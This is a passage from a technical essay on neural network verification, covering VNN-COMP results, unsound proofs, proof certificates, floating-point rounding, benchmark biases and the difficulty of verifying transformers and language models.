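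| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |

"Incorrect" here includes violations reported without a valid counterexample. But each tool loses exactly as many credited proofs as it gains incorrect results, so all the additional errors are claimed proofs.

### Sampling results counted as proofs

SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, entirely because of safeNLP, the benchmark of small sentence classifiers, where they rose from 21 to 403. SobolBox claimed proofs for 816 of the 1,080 instances there. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and found counterexamples to 647. If those counterexamples are genuine, at most 433 of the properties are true, and at least 383 of SobolBox's claims are false. Under zero tolerance, SobolBox still received credit for 795 proofs.

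These errors are expected because SobolBox relies on sampling and doesn't produce sound proofs. The competition counts even unsound "unsat" answers as proofs unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so under zero tolerance SobolBox had the third-highest number of credited proofs, ahead of PyRAT and CORA.

The tool's answers are often right. On LinearizeNN, a benchmark derived from an aircraft taxiing controller, it reported that 59 properties hold, the same number that five other tools proved. On a power-grid benchmark in the extended track, it received credit for 54 proofs, compared with 58 for α,β-CROWN. But nobody can use its answers as proofs, even when they are correct.

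### NNV on CIFAR-100

On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances of 2025, NNV claimed 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so at least 19 instances received both verdicts. Under the zero-tolerance rule, both tools received full credit and NNV ranked first on the benchmark. Every tool has the same number of counterexamples under both rules, so a counterexample that failed the strict replay apparently still earned points but didn't invalidate another tool's proof.

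With the small tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs were counted as incorrect and its score on the benchmark dropped to zero. NNV fell from fifth to sixth place in the overall ranking, behind nnenum.

The other 171 claims also warrant caution. α,β-CROWN left exactly 171 instances unrefuted, so NNV must have claimed a proof for every one of them. α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 of them. On TinyImageNet, which uses a similar residual network with larger images, NNV claimed no proofs.

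NNV's statistical method could well produce this pattern. A programming error could also explain the results. Kaulen and colleagues report only that the team chose its approach separately for each benchmark, and don't specify which one it used on CIFAR-100. The team's code is public, so someone could settle this by checking which method it selects for that benchmark.

### SoundnessBench

The most direct way to test whether a verifier produces false proofs is to give it properties known to be false. Ordinary false properties are too easy, because the verifier's initial attack would usually find a counterexample.

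*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how to hide counterexamples from these attacks. Its networks are trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct, robust answers at most others. An attack will usually miss the violation, so the verifier has to attempt a proof. The original study planted 206 such counterexamples and found bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

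The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version for the 2025 competition with 50 instances, in which every property is false. Three tools have results:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Claimed proofs | Unsettled | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 8 | 84 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 32 | 36 | 0 |

All 30 false proofs counted as correct under zero tolerance, although the benchmark's description states that none of the properties hold. The small tolerance resulted in penalties for all 30. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth.

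On SoundnessBench, the small tolerance was clearly the more accurate of the two rules, so many of the other errors it exposed are probably real. PyRAT's two errors are less certain because they come from MetaRoom, a benchmark of camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and could be borderline cases like y ≤ 2.

CORA did better on the benchmarks its team prepared for than its total suggests. Of its 20 incorrect results, 19 came from SoundnessBench and the cersyve safety certificates, which the team didn't list among its benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench and so knew how it worked. According to Ladner and colleagues, SoundnessBench returned in 2026 with an additional residual network, so the 2025 results may not describe the current versions of these tools.

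### False proofs that the competition would miss

When a benchmark's answers aren't known in advance, the organisers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. The reported number of incorrect results is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all errors.

A benchmark's chance of exposing errors depends on how its proposers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, they deliberately kept some instances with counterexamples, around 18 percent, to catch unsound results. For the vision transformers, they removed nearly all such instances, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems. No tool received a penalty on the vision transformer benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the 125 proofs are correct.

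A reported proof is more trustworthy when tools that use different methods agree on it. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum each proved 139 ACAS Xu properties and received no penalties on that benchmark. They rely on different techniques, including linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. On a benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results, so no other tool confirmed its 68 proofs.

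A private user can also run a second verifier. This takes little compute on small networks, but on the hardest instances there may be no second tool that can finish the proof.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record the steps of its proof in a certificate, which a much simpler program checks. The user then has to trust only the checker, not the verifier's search, which may involve thousands of lines of optimised code.

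For branch and bound, the certificate lists the cases and, for each case, the numbers by which to multiply known inequalities so that they add up to the required bound. For the small network and the property y ≤ 2.5, three cases are enough:

| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1 × (h2 ≤ 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1), 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1), 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
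| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

In the first case h1 is 0, so y = h2. Adding the three inequalities cancels x1 and x2 and leaves y ≤ 2. The checker performs this addition, confirms that 2 is less than 2.5 and checks that the three cases cover every input. It also has to check the linear upper bound on h2, which is valid only if z2 lies between −2 and 2. In a deeper network, every such bound on a neuron's input needs its own justification.

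The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If one is wrong, the sum fails to give the bound and the checker rejects the certificate. The checker can also calculate with exact fractions, so the proof doesn't depend on the verifier's rounded arithmetic. This matters for tools that call general-purpose solvers, whose heuristics can break soundness, according to Szász and colleagues.

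Marabou and NeuralSAT can both produce certificates. Marabou also has a certified checker. Its developers have proved that the checker's code is correct, so users have to trust very little software without proof.

The storage and computation needed to check a proof depend mainly on how many cases the verifier had to close. For the digit classifier from the memory tests, which has six layers of 256 neurons, a certificate that stores two 4-byte numbers per neuron (a slope and a multiplier for the assumed sign) would take about 12 KB per case. A proof with a thousand cases would then take 12 MB, which any computer can handle easily, and one with a million cases would take 12 GB, not counting the bounds inside the network. Checking should need much less computation than the search, because the checker evaluates each bound once, while the verifier may have tuned it over many steps. But using exact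 fractions would make each evaluation slower.

The 2025 competition didn't require certificates, so its counts of proofs don't reflect the computation needed to produce or check certificates. Kaulen and colleagues call mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers a longer-term goal. Even a checked certificate would apply to the network in exact arithmetic, leaving open whether the property holds with rounding on the deployment machine.

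### Verifying the code that runs

One way to close that gap is to verify the program that computes the network. A C program fixes the order of operations and the number formats, except where its mathematical library or compiler can vary them. General software verifiers can analyse such programs, including their rounding.

A proof about a function over the real numbers can be false for the program that computes it in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994.

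Eight software verifiers were tested on 912 C programs, 450 with a property known to be true and 462 with one known to be false. The programs range from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each run could use four processor cores, 15 GB of memory and 15 minutes of processor time. These limits are close to what a typical personal computer offers, so the results apply more directly to ordinary hardware than the competition's results do.

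The table gives the average share of correct verdicts across all eight tools and the number of correct verdicts for the two most successful tools. Incorrect verdicts are in brackets.

| Content of the program | Programs | Average of eight tools | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Networks with a limited slope | 108 | 9.8% | 55 | 16 |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 41 (24) | 16 |
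| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 36 (24) | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The average stays below 10 percent for every type of complete network. CBMC did much better than average, but most of its correct verdicts were refutations. Over the whole benchmark, it proved 66 of the 450 true properties, and ESBMC proved 76. CBMC also reported 121 violations that don't exist, while ESBMC made no errors. All the study's researchers help develop ESBMC, although they ran it unmodified.

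The SAT ReLU networks allow a rough comparison between ESBMC and the specialised verifiers. ESBMC solved all the programs that encode formulas with five variables, four of those with eight, and none with more. In the 2025 competition, three neural network verifiers solved every instance of a benchmark built in nearly the same way, with up to 100 variables. Accounting for a program's exact rounding therefore reduces the size of network that current tools can handle by a large factor.

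Software verifiers have bugs too. PeSCo reported ten false properties as true, all on SAT ReLU networks. An older version of ESBMC gave 295 incorrect verdicts because of a faulty algorithm, which its developers discovered only after they released the first edition of the benchmark. They removed those errors, but later versions have not improved steadily. The 2024 version gave 162 correct verdicts, the 2025 version gave 231 but made ten errors, and the 2026 version gave 114 and made none.

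### Does rounding matter in practice?

There is good evidence that these differences are tiny and that real networks rarely come close enough to violating a property for them to matter. Manino and colleagues translated two older competition benchmarks into C and replayed the known counterexamples for 208 instances. Counterexamples for 206 of them still worked, although the translated program may round differently from the software that found them. For the other two instances, none of the eleven known counterexamples worked.

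This supports the objection for most instances, but it tests counterexamples instead of proofs. A proof is at risk when the output comes very close to its limit somewhere in the input set, and a verifier that returns only "unsat" doesn't show how close the output comes.

A user can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stronger property. If the deployed network must satisfy y ≤ 2.5, a proof of y ≤ 2.49 for the exact network leaves 0.01 for rounding. Numerical analysis provides a limit on how much is needed. If every operation rounds correctly to 32 bits, a sum of n products is off by at most about

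n × 2^−24 × (sum of the products' absolute values)

in whatever order the machine adds them. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, this is about 0.02 percent of the sum of absolute values, and the actual error is usually much smaller. In the example with 16,777,216, the same formula gives a limit of about 6, so it would have warned the user that a result of 1 could be meaningless. The errors also pass through the later layers, whose weights can enlarge them, so the margin has to cover the whole network. Some fast methods for convolutions rearrange the arithmetic and need a separate analysis.

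A small margin is therefore probably enough for 32-bit networks with moderate weights, unless someone designed the network to exploit rounding. The objection is much weaker for the shorter number formats that many AI chips use to save time and memory. In the 16-bit format BFloat16, a single operation can be off by 0.4 percent, about 65,000 times as much as in 32-bit arithmetic. A margin large enough to cover such errors in every layer could easily make the property impossible to prove.

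## What a benchmark result supports about other networks and properties

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of the main-track instances within minutes. To conclude from this that people can verify neural networks in general on their own computers, one needs six premises:

1. The credited verdicts are correct.
2. The networks in the benchmarks resemble the networks people use.
3. The properties are the ones people need.
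4. The choice of instances doesn't make verification look easier or harder than it is.
5. Ordinary users can match the results of developers who tuned their own tools.
6. The competition machines are comparable to ordinary hardware.

The winner's verdicts are probably correct, since it received no penalties in 2025 under either rule for counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run it. A counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, so two tools can both get credit for opposite verdicts on the same instance.

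The hardware premise holds only for someone with an expensive desktop, because no cheaper desktop matches the machine the winner ran on. The other four premises are harder to judge, partly because the published scores are easy to misread.

### What a score of 100 means

A tool gets 10 points for each correct verdict, loses 150 for each wrong one and gets nothing for an unsettled instance. One error therefore cancels fifteen correct verdicts. If a verdict is correct with probability p, reporting it gains points on average when

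10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 0.9375. The penalty deters wild guesses, but a tool can still gain from answers that are only 95 percent certain, and it gains more if nobody detects the errors.

For each benchmark, the organisers then divide a tool's points by the highest number any tool achieved and multiply by 100. A score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for 2025:

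| Tool | Benchmark | Solved | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CORA | 153 of 180 (85%) | 1,530 | 100 |
| PyRAT | CORA | 148 of 180 (82%) | 1,480 | 96.7 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-100, small tolerance | 129 of 200 (65%) | 1,290 | 100 |
| CORA | cersyve | 11 of 12 (92%) | −40 | 0 |

With the small tolerance for counterexamples, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 1,600 across sixteen benchmarks, even though it did not settle 71 CIFAR-100 instances. CORA scored zero on cersyve because the penalty for its one wrong verdict exceeded the points from its eleven correct ones.

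Every benchmark also has the same weight, whatever its size, so one cersyve instance is worth up to 8.3 points of the total and one safeNLP instance about 0.09. As a result, a tool can rank above another that solved more instances. In 2025, nnenum solved 1,596 main-track instances and NNV solved 1,101, but NNV ranked higher under the zero-tolerance rule, partly because it entered more benchmarks.

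The time limits also need careful interpretation, because they depend mostly on how many instances a proposer wanted to include and have little to do with how long an engineer would be willing to wait. The limits for all the instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours (21,600 seconds), so the average limit for n instances is at most 21,600/n seconds. That allows an average of 108 seconds for 200 images, 20 seconds for the 1,080 safeNLP sentences and 20 minutes for the 18 VGG-16 instances. Some proposers set shorter limits than the rule allows. The CORA team could have allowed 120 seconds per instance but chose 30 to encourage fast verification.

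In 2026, two benchmarks exceeded the cap, with time limits of 15 and 11.5 hours. The limits for all 30 benchmarks totalled 147.5 hours per tool, and the organisers have to pay for the machines.

### Networks that researchers rebuilt

Several benchmark networks differ from the designs they represent. One example is the benchmark for learned indexes, which use neural networks to predict where a database stores a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the first network's output determines which network in the next stage makes the prediction. Most verifiers don't support this kind of selection, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree.

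In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in nn4sys, the benchmark that includes these networks. Those proofs don't apply to the original trees. However, the replacement isn't obviously easier to verify, and an engineer could probably verify a tree in pieces by working out which inputs reach each second-stage network and verifying that network on those inputs alone.

The changes to the vision transformers matter more. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The base version of the original vision transformer has twelve layers, twelve heads and about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many parameters as the benchmark networks. The benchmark networks also divide an image into 4 or 16 patches, while the usual setup for larger photographs uses 196. Attention therefore has to relate 16 or 256 pairs of patches instead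 of 38,416.

The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the current values and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, it turns two different values into +1 and −1 however close they are, so a tiny change can flip both signs. Batch normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation that are fixed after training. If these are 3 and 2, it computes (x − 3)/2, which a verifier can bound exactly.

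The same team replaced the backbone of the object detector YOLOv2, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. It takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, a sixty-fourth of the area of YOLOv2's usual 416 × 416. To reduce the complexity of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the team kept only two of the four models from 2022.

Not every change makes verification easier. The ml4acopf networks predict settings for a power grid, with an added part that calculates how far a prediction violates the grid's constraints. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express the sines, cosines and squares in this calculation, so they are in the network, where the verifier has to bound them.

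The premise is most plausible for small networks with few inputs. Collins Aerospace supplied its own networks for estimating a component's life, and the ACAS Xu networks are prototypes of a real system. A controller that reads a few sensors doesn't need millions of parameters, so these benchmarks may well resemble what an engineer would want to verify. The transformer and detector benchmarks show progress on difficult operations but are weak evidence about the full-size models.

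The number of instances also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 2026 main track has 3,373 instances but only 467 networks, and 381 of those networks come from five benchmarks. TinyImageNet, VGG-16 and YOLO contribute one network each. Any generalisation from the 200 transformer instances to other transformers is based on two networks, both from the same team.

### Properties that people need

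A rough classification of the 2026 main track shows how much of it consists of robustness around given examples:

| Type of property | Benchmarks | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier or detector keeps its answer around an example | 12 | 2,377 | 70% |
| A controller, predictor or other component behaves as required | 8 | 684 | 20% |
| Synthetic or rewritten test problems | 4 | 312 | 9% |

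The synthetic properties have no practical use in themselves. For instance, in the benchmark with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, the output is compared with a random number, and whether it must be above or below that number is also chosen at random. Such instances are useful for comparing verifiers, but their results shouldn't count as evidence for claims about practical use.

Robustness properties can be weaker than they sound. For example, the YOLO property holds if at least one bounding box still predicts the right object with enough confidence, so it doesn't rule out additional false detections. It also applies to the network's raw output, before later processing turns it into a final list of objects.

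Cordeiro and colleagues describe a more general difficulty, which they call the embedding gap. A requirement such as "do not report clear of conflict when an aircraft is straight ahead" concerns aircraft, but the network receives numbers. The complete system consists of a step e that turns the situation into numbers, the network f, and a step u that turns its output into an action:

action = u(f(e(situation)))

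A verifier proves something about f. For ACAS Xu this is nearly enough, because e only measures a distance, angles and speeds, and the engineers who designed the software wrote the properties. For a camera, e includes the lens, the light and everything in view, and no one can state which arrays of pixels it might produce, so a proved statement about pixels may be only loosely related to the requirement. There is also a gap on the output side, because VNN-COMP covers single decisions. Sasaki and colleagues run a separate event for systems in which each decision affects the next.

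König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) defend robustness benchmarks in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They argue that most verification tasks can be translated into local robustness queries, and therefore expect their findings on robustness to apply broadly. The translation lets a robustness verifier take other properties as input, but it doesn't make them equally easy to verify. A property that covers every state of a machine still covers a large region after translation, so success with tiny changes to a photograph is little guide to success with that property.

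The range of properties is growing. Four benchmarks in the 2026 extended track exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, and they include new monotonicity properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Each has 50 instances, so they make up only 200 of the 3,618 instances and hardly affect the totals yet.

### How the choice of instances changes the result

Filtering can make a benchmark harder than the problems that arise in ordinary use. The α,β-CROWN team removed instances that were easy to prove, and most of those with known counterexamples, from its transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. For the transformers, it searched for counterexamples with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

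An ordinary user would not throw away the easy cases. Suppose the filter removes a share r of all instances, and a verifier settles every removed instance and a share s of the rest. Over all the instances it then settles

r + (1 − r)s

The best tool of 2025 solved 125 of the 200 transformer instances, so s = 0.625. The benchmark's description doesn't include the share of images that the filter removed. If it were 80 percent, for example, the share solved over all images would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.925, or 92.5 percent. A filtered score can therefore be much lower than an unfiltered one.

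On Konstantin Kaulen's six classifiers, α,β-CROWN timed out on 8 percent of the correctly classified images in the complete test sets, but left 37 percent of the 60 competition images unsettled. The competition's shorter time limit explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Other choices have the opposite effect. Proposers often train their networks to be robust, which makes proofs easier. The two transformers classify only 60 and 62 percent of the ordinary test images correctly, and a more accurate classifier would probably be harder to verify. The ml4acopf team adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violation until a simple attack no longer found counterexamples, which raises the share of true properties. The six-hour cap discourages benchmarks whose instances need hours each. Nobody has measured these effects together, so the direction of the overall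 bias is unknown.

Competing teams also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, and other teams with a tool in the competition proposed at least five more. Participants then voted on which benchmarks entered the main track, and a team whose tool can't read a network has little reason to vote for it. In 2025 the transformers, VGG-16 and YOLO were all in the extended track, which didn't count towards the main ranking. By 2026 all three were in the main track. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own event, where agreeing on benchmarks required compromises that may favour some tools.

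The proposers' influence on the benchmarks doesn't seem to explain who wins. The α,β-CROWN team contributed to four of the sixteen main-track benchmarks of 2025. Under the zero-tolerance rule, its tool scored 99 or 100 on each of the other twelve, and its lowest score, 67.9, was on the team's own CIFAR-100 benchmark. The proposers' influence matters more when generalizing from the results to other networks and properties, because researchers tend to propose networks that current methods can at least attempt.

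### Tuned tools and default settings

Developers see the benchmarks in advance and can choose settings for each one, as the NNV team does, but they must do so before the organisers release the final test instances. Someone with a new network starts without settings already chosen for it.

Two entries suggest what is possible without benchmark-specific tuning. The NeuralSAT team does none, and its tool settled 2,637 of the 3,373 main-track instances in 2026, or 78 percent. SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote partly to estimate what non-experts can achieve, settled 46 percent, though mostly by finding counterexamples. Both tools were still written by people who know the field well and run on competition machines.

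König and colleagues tested the user's situation more directly, with tools that are now several generations old. They collected 79 networks from the research literature, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for CIFAR-10, and sampled 100 images for each. The main experiment used a radius of 0.012, about three brightness steps. Five verifiers ran on a single processor core with 3 GB of memory, and three ran on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 11 GB. All eight used their default settings and had one hour per instance. The study took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics card time.

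Matthias König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), also reports the full results. At least one of the three graphics card tools solved 2,308 of the 2,500 digit instances on ReLU networks, with 2,180 proofs and 128 counterexamples. The tools solved about as many CIFAR-10 instances, 2,364 of 2,500, but only 102 of these were proofs. Of the instances that were not refuted, the tools proved 92 percent for digits and 43 percent for CIFAR-10. The study's method doesn't exclude images that a network already misclassifies, so some of the refutations may be trivial.

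This is good evidence that old consumer hardware and default settings were enough to verify many small digit classifiers, but it is much less encouraging for CIFAR-10.

The study's main finding was that no tool was best everywhere. König and colleagues measured how the tools complement each other using the Shapley value, a tool's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the tools to a collection. Suppose tool A solves instances 1, 2 and 3, and tool B solves 3 and 4. A contributes three instances if it comes first and two if it comes second, averaging 2.5. B contributes two if it comes first and one if it comes second, averaging 1.5. The values add up to 4, the number of instances that at least one tool solves.

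On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, the values were 1,066 for BaDNB, 693 for α,β-CROWN and 604 for MN-BaB. BaDNB solved 250 instances that neither of the others could. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, but at least one of the other two tools also solved each of them. Combining tools also helped on a processor. With an hour per instance, Neurify alone solved 915 CIFAR-10 instances, while splitting the hour equally between Neurify and VeriNet solved 963.

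Some of this reflects software compatibility rather than better algorithms. For instance, Neurify could not read networks that expect images in a three-dimensional format. When König analysed the 2022 competition in the same way, α,β-CROWN dominated the other tools that run on graphics cards almost completely. He attributes the difference mainly to the range of networks, since the competition used 17 for image robustness and the Leiden study used 79. Tuning may also have contributed, because the developers had prepared their tools for those 17. Either way, a user whose first verifier fails has good reason to try a second.

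### What an unsettled instance shows

An instance that a verifier fails to settle within 100 seconds may still be feasible. Some ACAS Xu instances that once took days now take less than two minutes.

A user with one important property could also let the verifier run overnight. Eight hours is 288 times as long as 100 seconds. In the worst case, where each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, that pays for only about eight more neurons. König's results show how little a longer limit can help in practice. To compare the cost of processors and graphics cards, he also evaluated the graphics card tools with a limit of about 77 seconds instead of an hour. These are the numbers of instances solved, out of 2,500 for each set of ReLU networks:

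| Tool | Digits, 77 s | Digits, 1 hour | CIFAR-10, 77 s | CIFAR-10, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,245 | 2,247 | 1,819 | 1,828 |
| BaDNB | 1,171 | 1,188 | 2,217 | 2,332 |
| MN-BaB | 2,083 | 2,103 | 1,622 | 1,639 |

α,β-CROWN settled nine more CIFAR-10 instances with a one-hour limit than with a 77-second limit. BaDNB settled almost 400 more than α,β-CROWN, even with the short limit. Many of the instances that α,β-CROWN left unsettled were therefore not especially hard.

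Software errors can also look like difficulty in a table of results. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, each of the five processor-based tools failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances for reasons other than time or memory, mostly because it did not support the network's structure. More memory didn't always help. With 3 GB, nnenum ran out of memory on 746 digit instances. With 30 GB, it no longer ran out of memory but timed out on 667.

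In 2025, no entry settled the 75 remaining transformer instances within 100 seconds using that year's software and the entry's chosen settings. This doesn't show that small transformers are beyond verification.

### Claims that the results support

The published results support the following statements:

- On a machine with one 24 GB graphics card, the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN received credit for 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples on 3,373 chosen instances, with settings from its developers and average limits of 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.
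- Three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds per instance. This covers the benchmark's ten properties on the networks to which they apply, so it involves no sampling.
- The same version of α,β-CROWN would probably settle between 74 and 85 percent of further CIFAR-100 test images on the same two networks, if someone filtered and sampled them in the same way and kept the 100-second limit. This is a 95 percent interval around the observed 160 of 200. It covers new images, not new networks.
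- With default settings, an hour per instance and an 11 GB consumer graphics card, at least one of three older verifiers reported proofs of robustness at a radius of 0.012 for 2,180 of 2,500 images on 25 digit classifiers.

No comparable percentage exists for neural networks in general, because nobody has drawn a random sample of the networks and properties that people would want to verify.

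## Whether the methods extend to language models and other large models

A large language model reads a text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and writes by choosing one token after another. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers generally consider sound verification of such models infeasible because of their scale. Most language models are also transformers, and their attention layers multiply uncertain numbers, which quickly loosens the bounds. Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need a formal statement of the property, and nobody has an agreed one for a requirement such as "gives no harmful advice".

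### Why attention loosens the bounds

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the values.

Take a single product qk, where q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Two planes lie above it:

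qk ≤ q − k + 1

qk ≤ k − q + 1

The gaps are (1 + q)(1 − k) and (1 − q)(1 + k), which are never negative in this range. At q = k = 0, both planes equal 1, although the product is 0. In general, even the lower of the two planes can exceed the product by a quarter of the width of q's range times the width of k's range.

GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, computes each attention score by adding 64 products and dividing the sum by 8. If every number in the query and the key can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the planes can overstate the score by up to 0.08. If the numbers can vary by 0.2, the error can reach 0.32. Because softmax uses exponentials, an error of 0.32 can inflate a token's weight relative to the others by 38 percent.

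A verifier would get the best bound by using whichever plane is lower at each point, but the number of planes would then grow exponentially through the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the lower plane as the first plane minus a ReLU and replace that ReLU with a line of slope α. This gives a whole family of valid planes:

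qk ≤ (1 − α)(q − k + 1) + α(k − q + 1), for any α from 0 to 1

An older method always uses α = 0, which gives an upper bound of 3 at q = 1 and k = −1, where the product is −1. With α = 0.5, the bound is 1 everywhere, which is the product's true maximum over the square. The tool BuFFeT tunes a separate α for each product by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes.

Softmax loosens the bounds in a different way. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10. Their attention weights add up to 1, so the output is always 10. If each score can move by 0.5 in either direction around zero, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that bounds the weights separately does not account for their sum, so it computes an output range of 5.4 to 14.6.

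*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reduces this loss. It proves that the worst case always puts each score at either the minimum or the maximum of its range. That leaves 2^n combinations for n tokens, but only about n of these combinations need checking once the tokens are sorted by value. The resulting bound is the tightest possible from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound would have to use how the scores depend on each other and on the values.

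Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes the remaining difficulty to the products. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find a single attention head's exact worst case in polynomial time, even when the other tokens vary within boxes. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. If the scores can vary by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case is hard.

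Lists of replacement words are much easier than boxes. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has 10 allowed spellings or synonyms, which makes 10^20 sentences. A head with scores s and values v has an output above some number r exactly when

sum of e^s · (v − r) > 0

For a fixed query, each position contributes its own term, so the program can choose the worst option for each position separately. It needs to check 200 terms for each r it tries, and it can repeat this for every listed query. This works for one head, but the next layer receives a mixture of all the positions, so the program can no longer choose for each position separately.

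Ataei tested his general method on the attention heads of GPT-2 small. It gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. He changed each head's numerical inputs rather than the model's input text, so the test gives no guarantee about GPT-2 as a whole.

Extending verification from one attention head to the whole model is hard because the errors grow with depth. Wider ranges from one layer widen the ranges of the next layer's queries and keys, and doubling both widths quadruples the possible error in their product. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, intervals grow as ρ^k over k layers even without such products, where ρ depends on the absolute values of the weights.

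### The largest transformers with a proof

Liu and colleagues appear to have verified larger transformers over a whole set of inputs than anyone else in 2025 or 2026. Their biggest network has six layers with eight attention heads each. Judging by the layer sizes, it has roughly 8 to 9 million weights, not counting its table of word vectors. That is over a hundred times the size of the vision transformers in VNN-COMP, but language models with 70 billion parameters are thousands of times larger still.

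These networks classify reviews as positive or negative. The property requires the answer to stay the same when one word's vector changes by a total of at most ε, and the tool searches for the largest ε for which it can prove this. Liu and colleagues used two A6000 workstation cards. The table gives average times per task on two collections of reviews.

| Network | α = 0 | α tuned |
|---|---|---|
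| 1 layer | 0.06 and 0.08 s | 6 and 3 s |
| 3 layers | 1.1 and 0.9 s | 102 and 78 s |
| 6 layers | 11 and 8 s | 974 and 673 s |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4 and 2 s | 281 and 175 s |

For the six-layer networks, tuning made the proved radius up to 3.6 times as large. One consumer card could probably run the faster versions if it has enough memory, but two workstation cards are more than ordinary hardware.

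A proof at some radius means little unless the region contains the vector of at least one other word, because a small enough radius is usually provable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their region may contain few meaningful ones. They also simplified the networks' normalisation by leaving out the variance. The α,β-CROWN team simplified it differently for its vision transformers.

### A property that nobody can write down

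Even a verifier fast enough for a complete language model would need a property to check, consisting of the set X of inputs and the constraint ψ. X can be defined in principle, since texts of limited length form a finite set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. An engineer could define X as all of them, or as a list of rewordings.

The constraint is harder to specify. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for an adult and dangerous for a child, so its harmfulness depends on facts that the text doesn't contain. Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure. Specification languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe, make a property shorter and easier to check for mistakes, but someone still has to decide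 what the property is.

The usual substitute is a program that checks each reply, such as a search for forbidden strings or a trained classifier. This makes ψ formal, but the proof shows only that the replies pass the program's check. If a classifier misses polite but dangerous advice, a model that gives such advice can still pass verification.

### What a safeNLP proof covers

The safeNLP benchmark uses a classifier with only about 4,000 parameters, but even here a proof about numerical inputs can fall far short of a claim about language. Each proof covers a box around the 30-number vectors that a separate language model computed for variants of one sentence.

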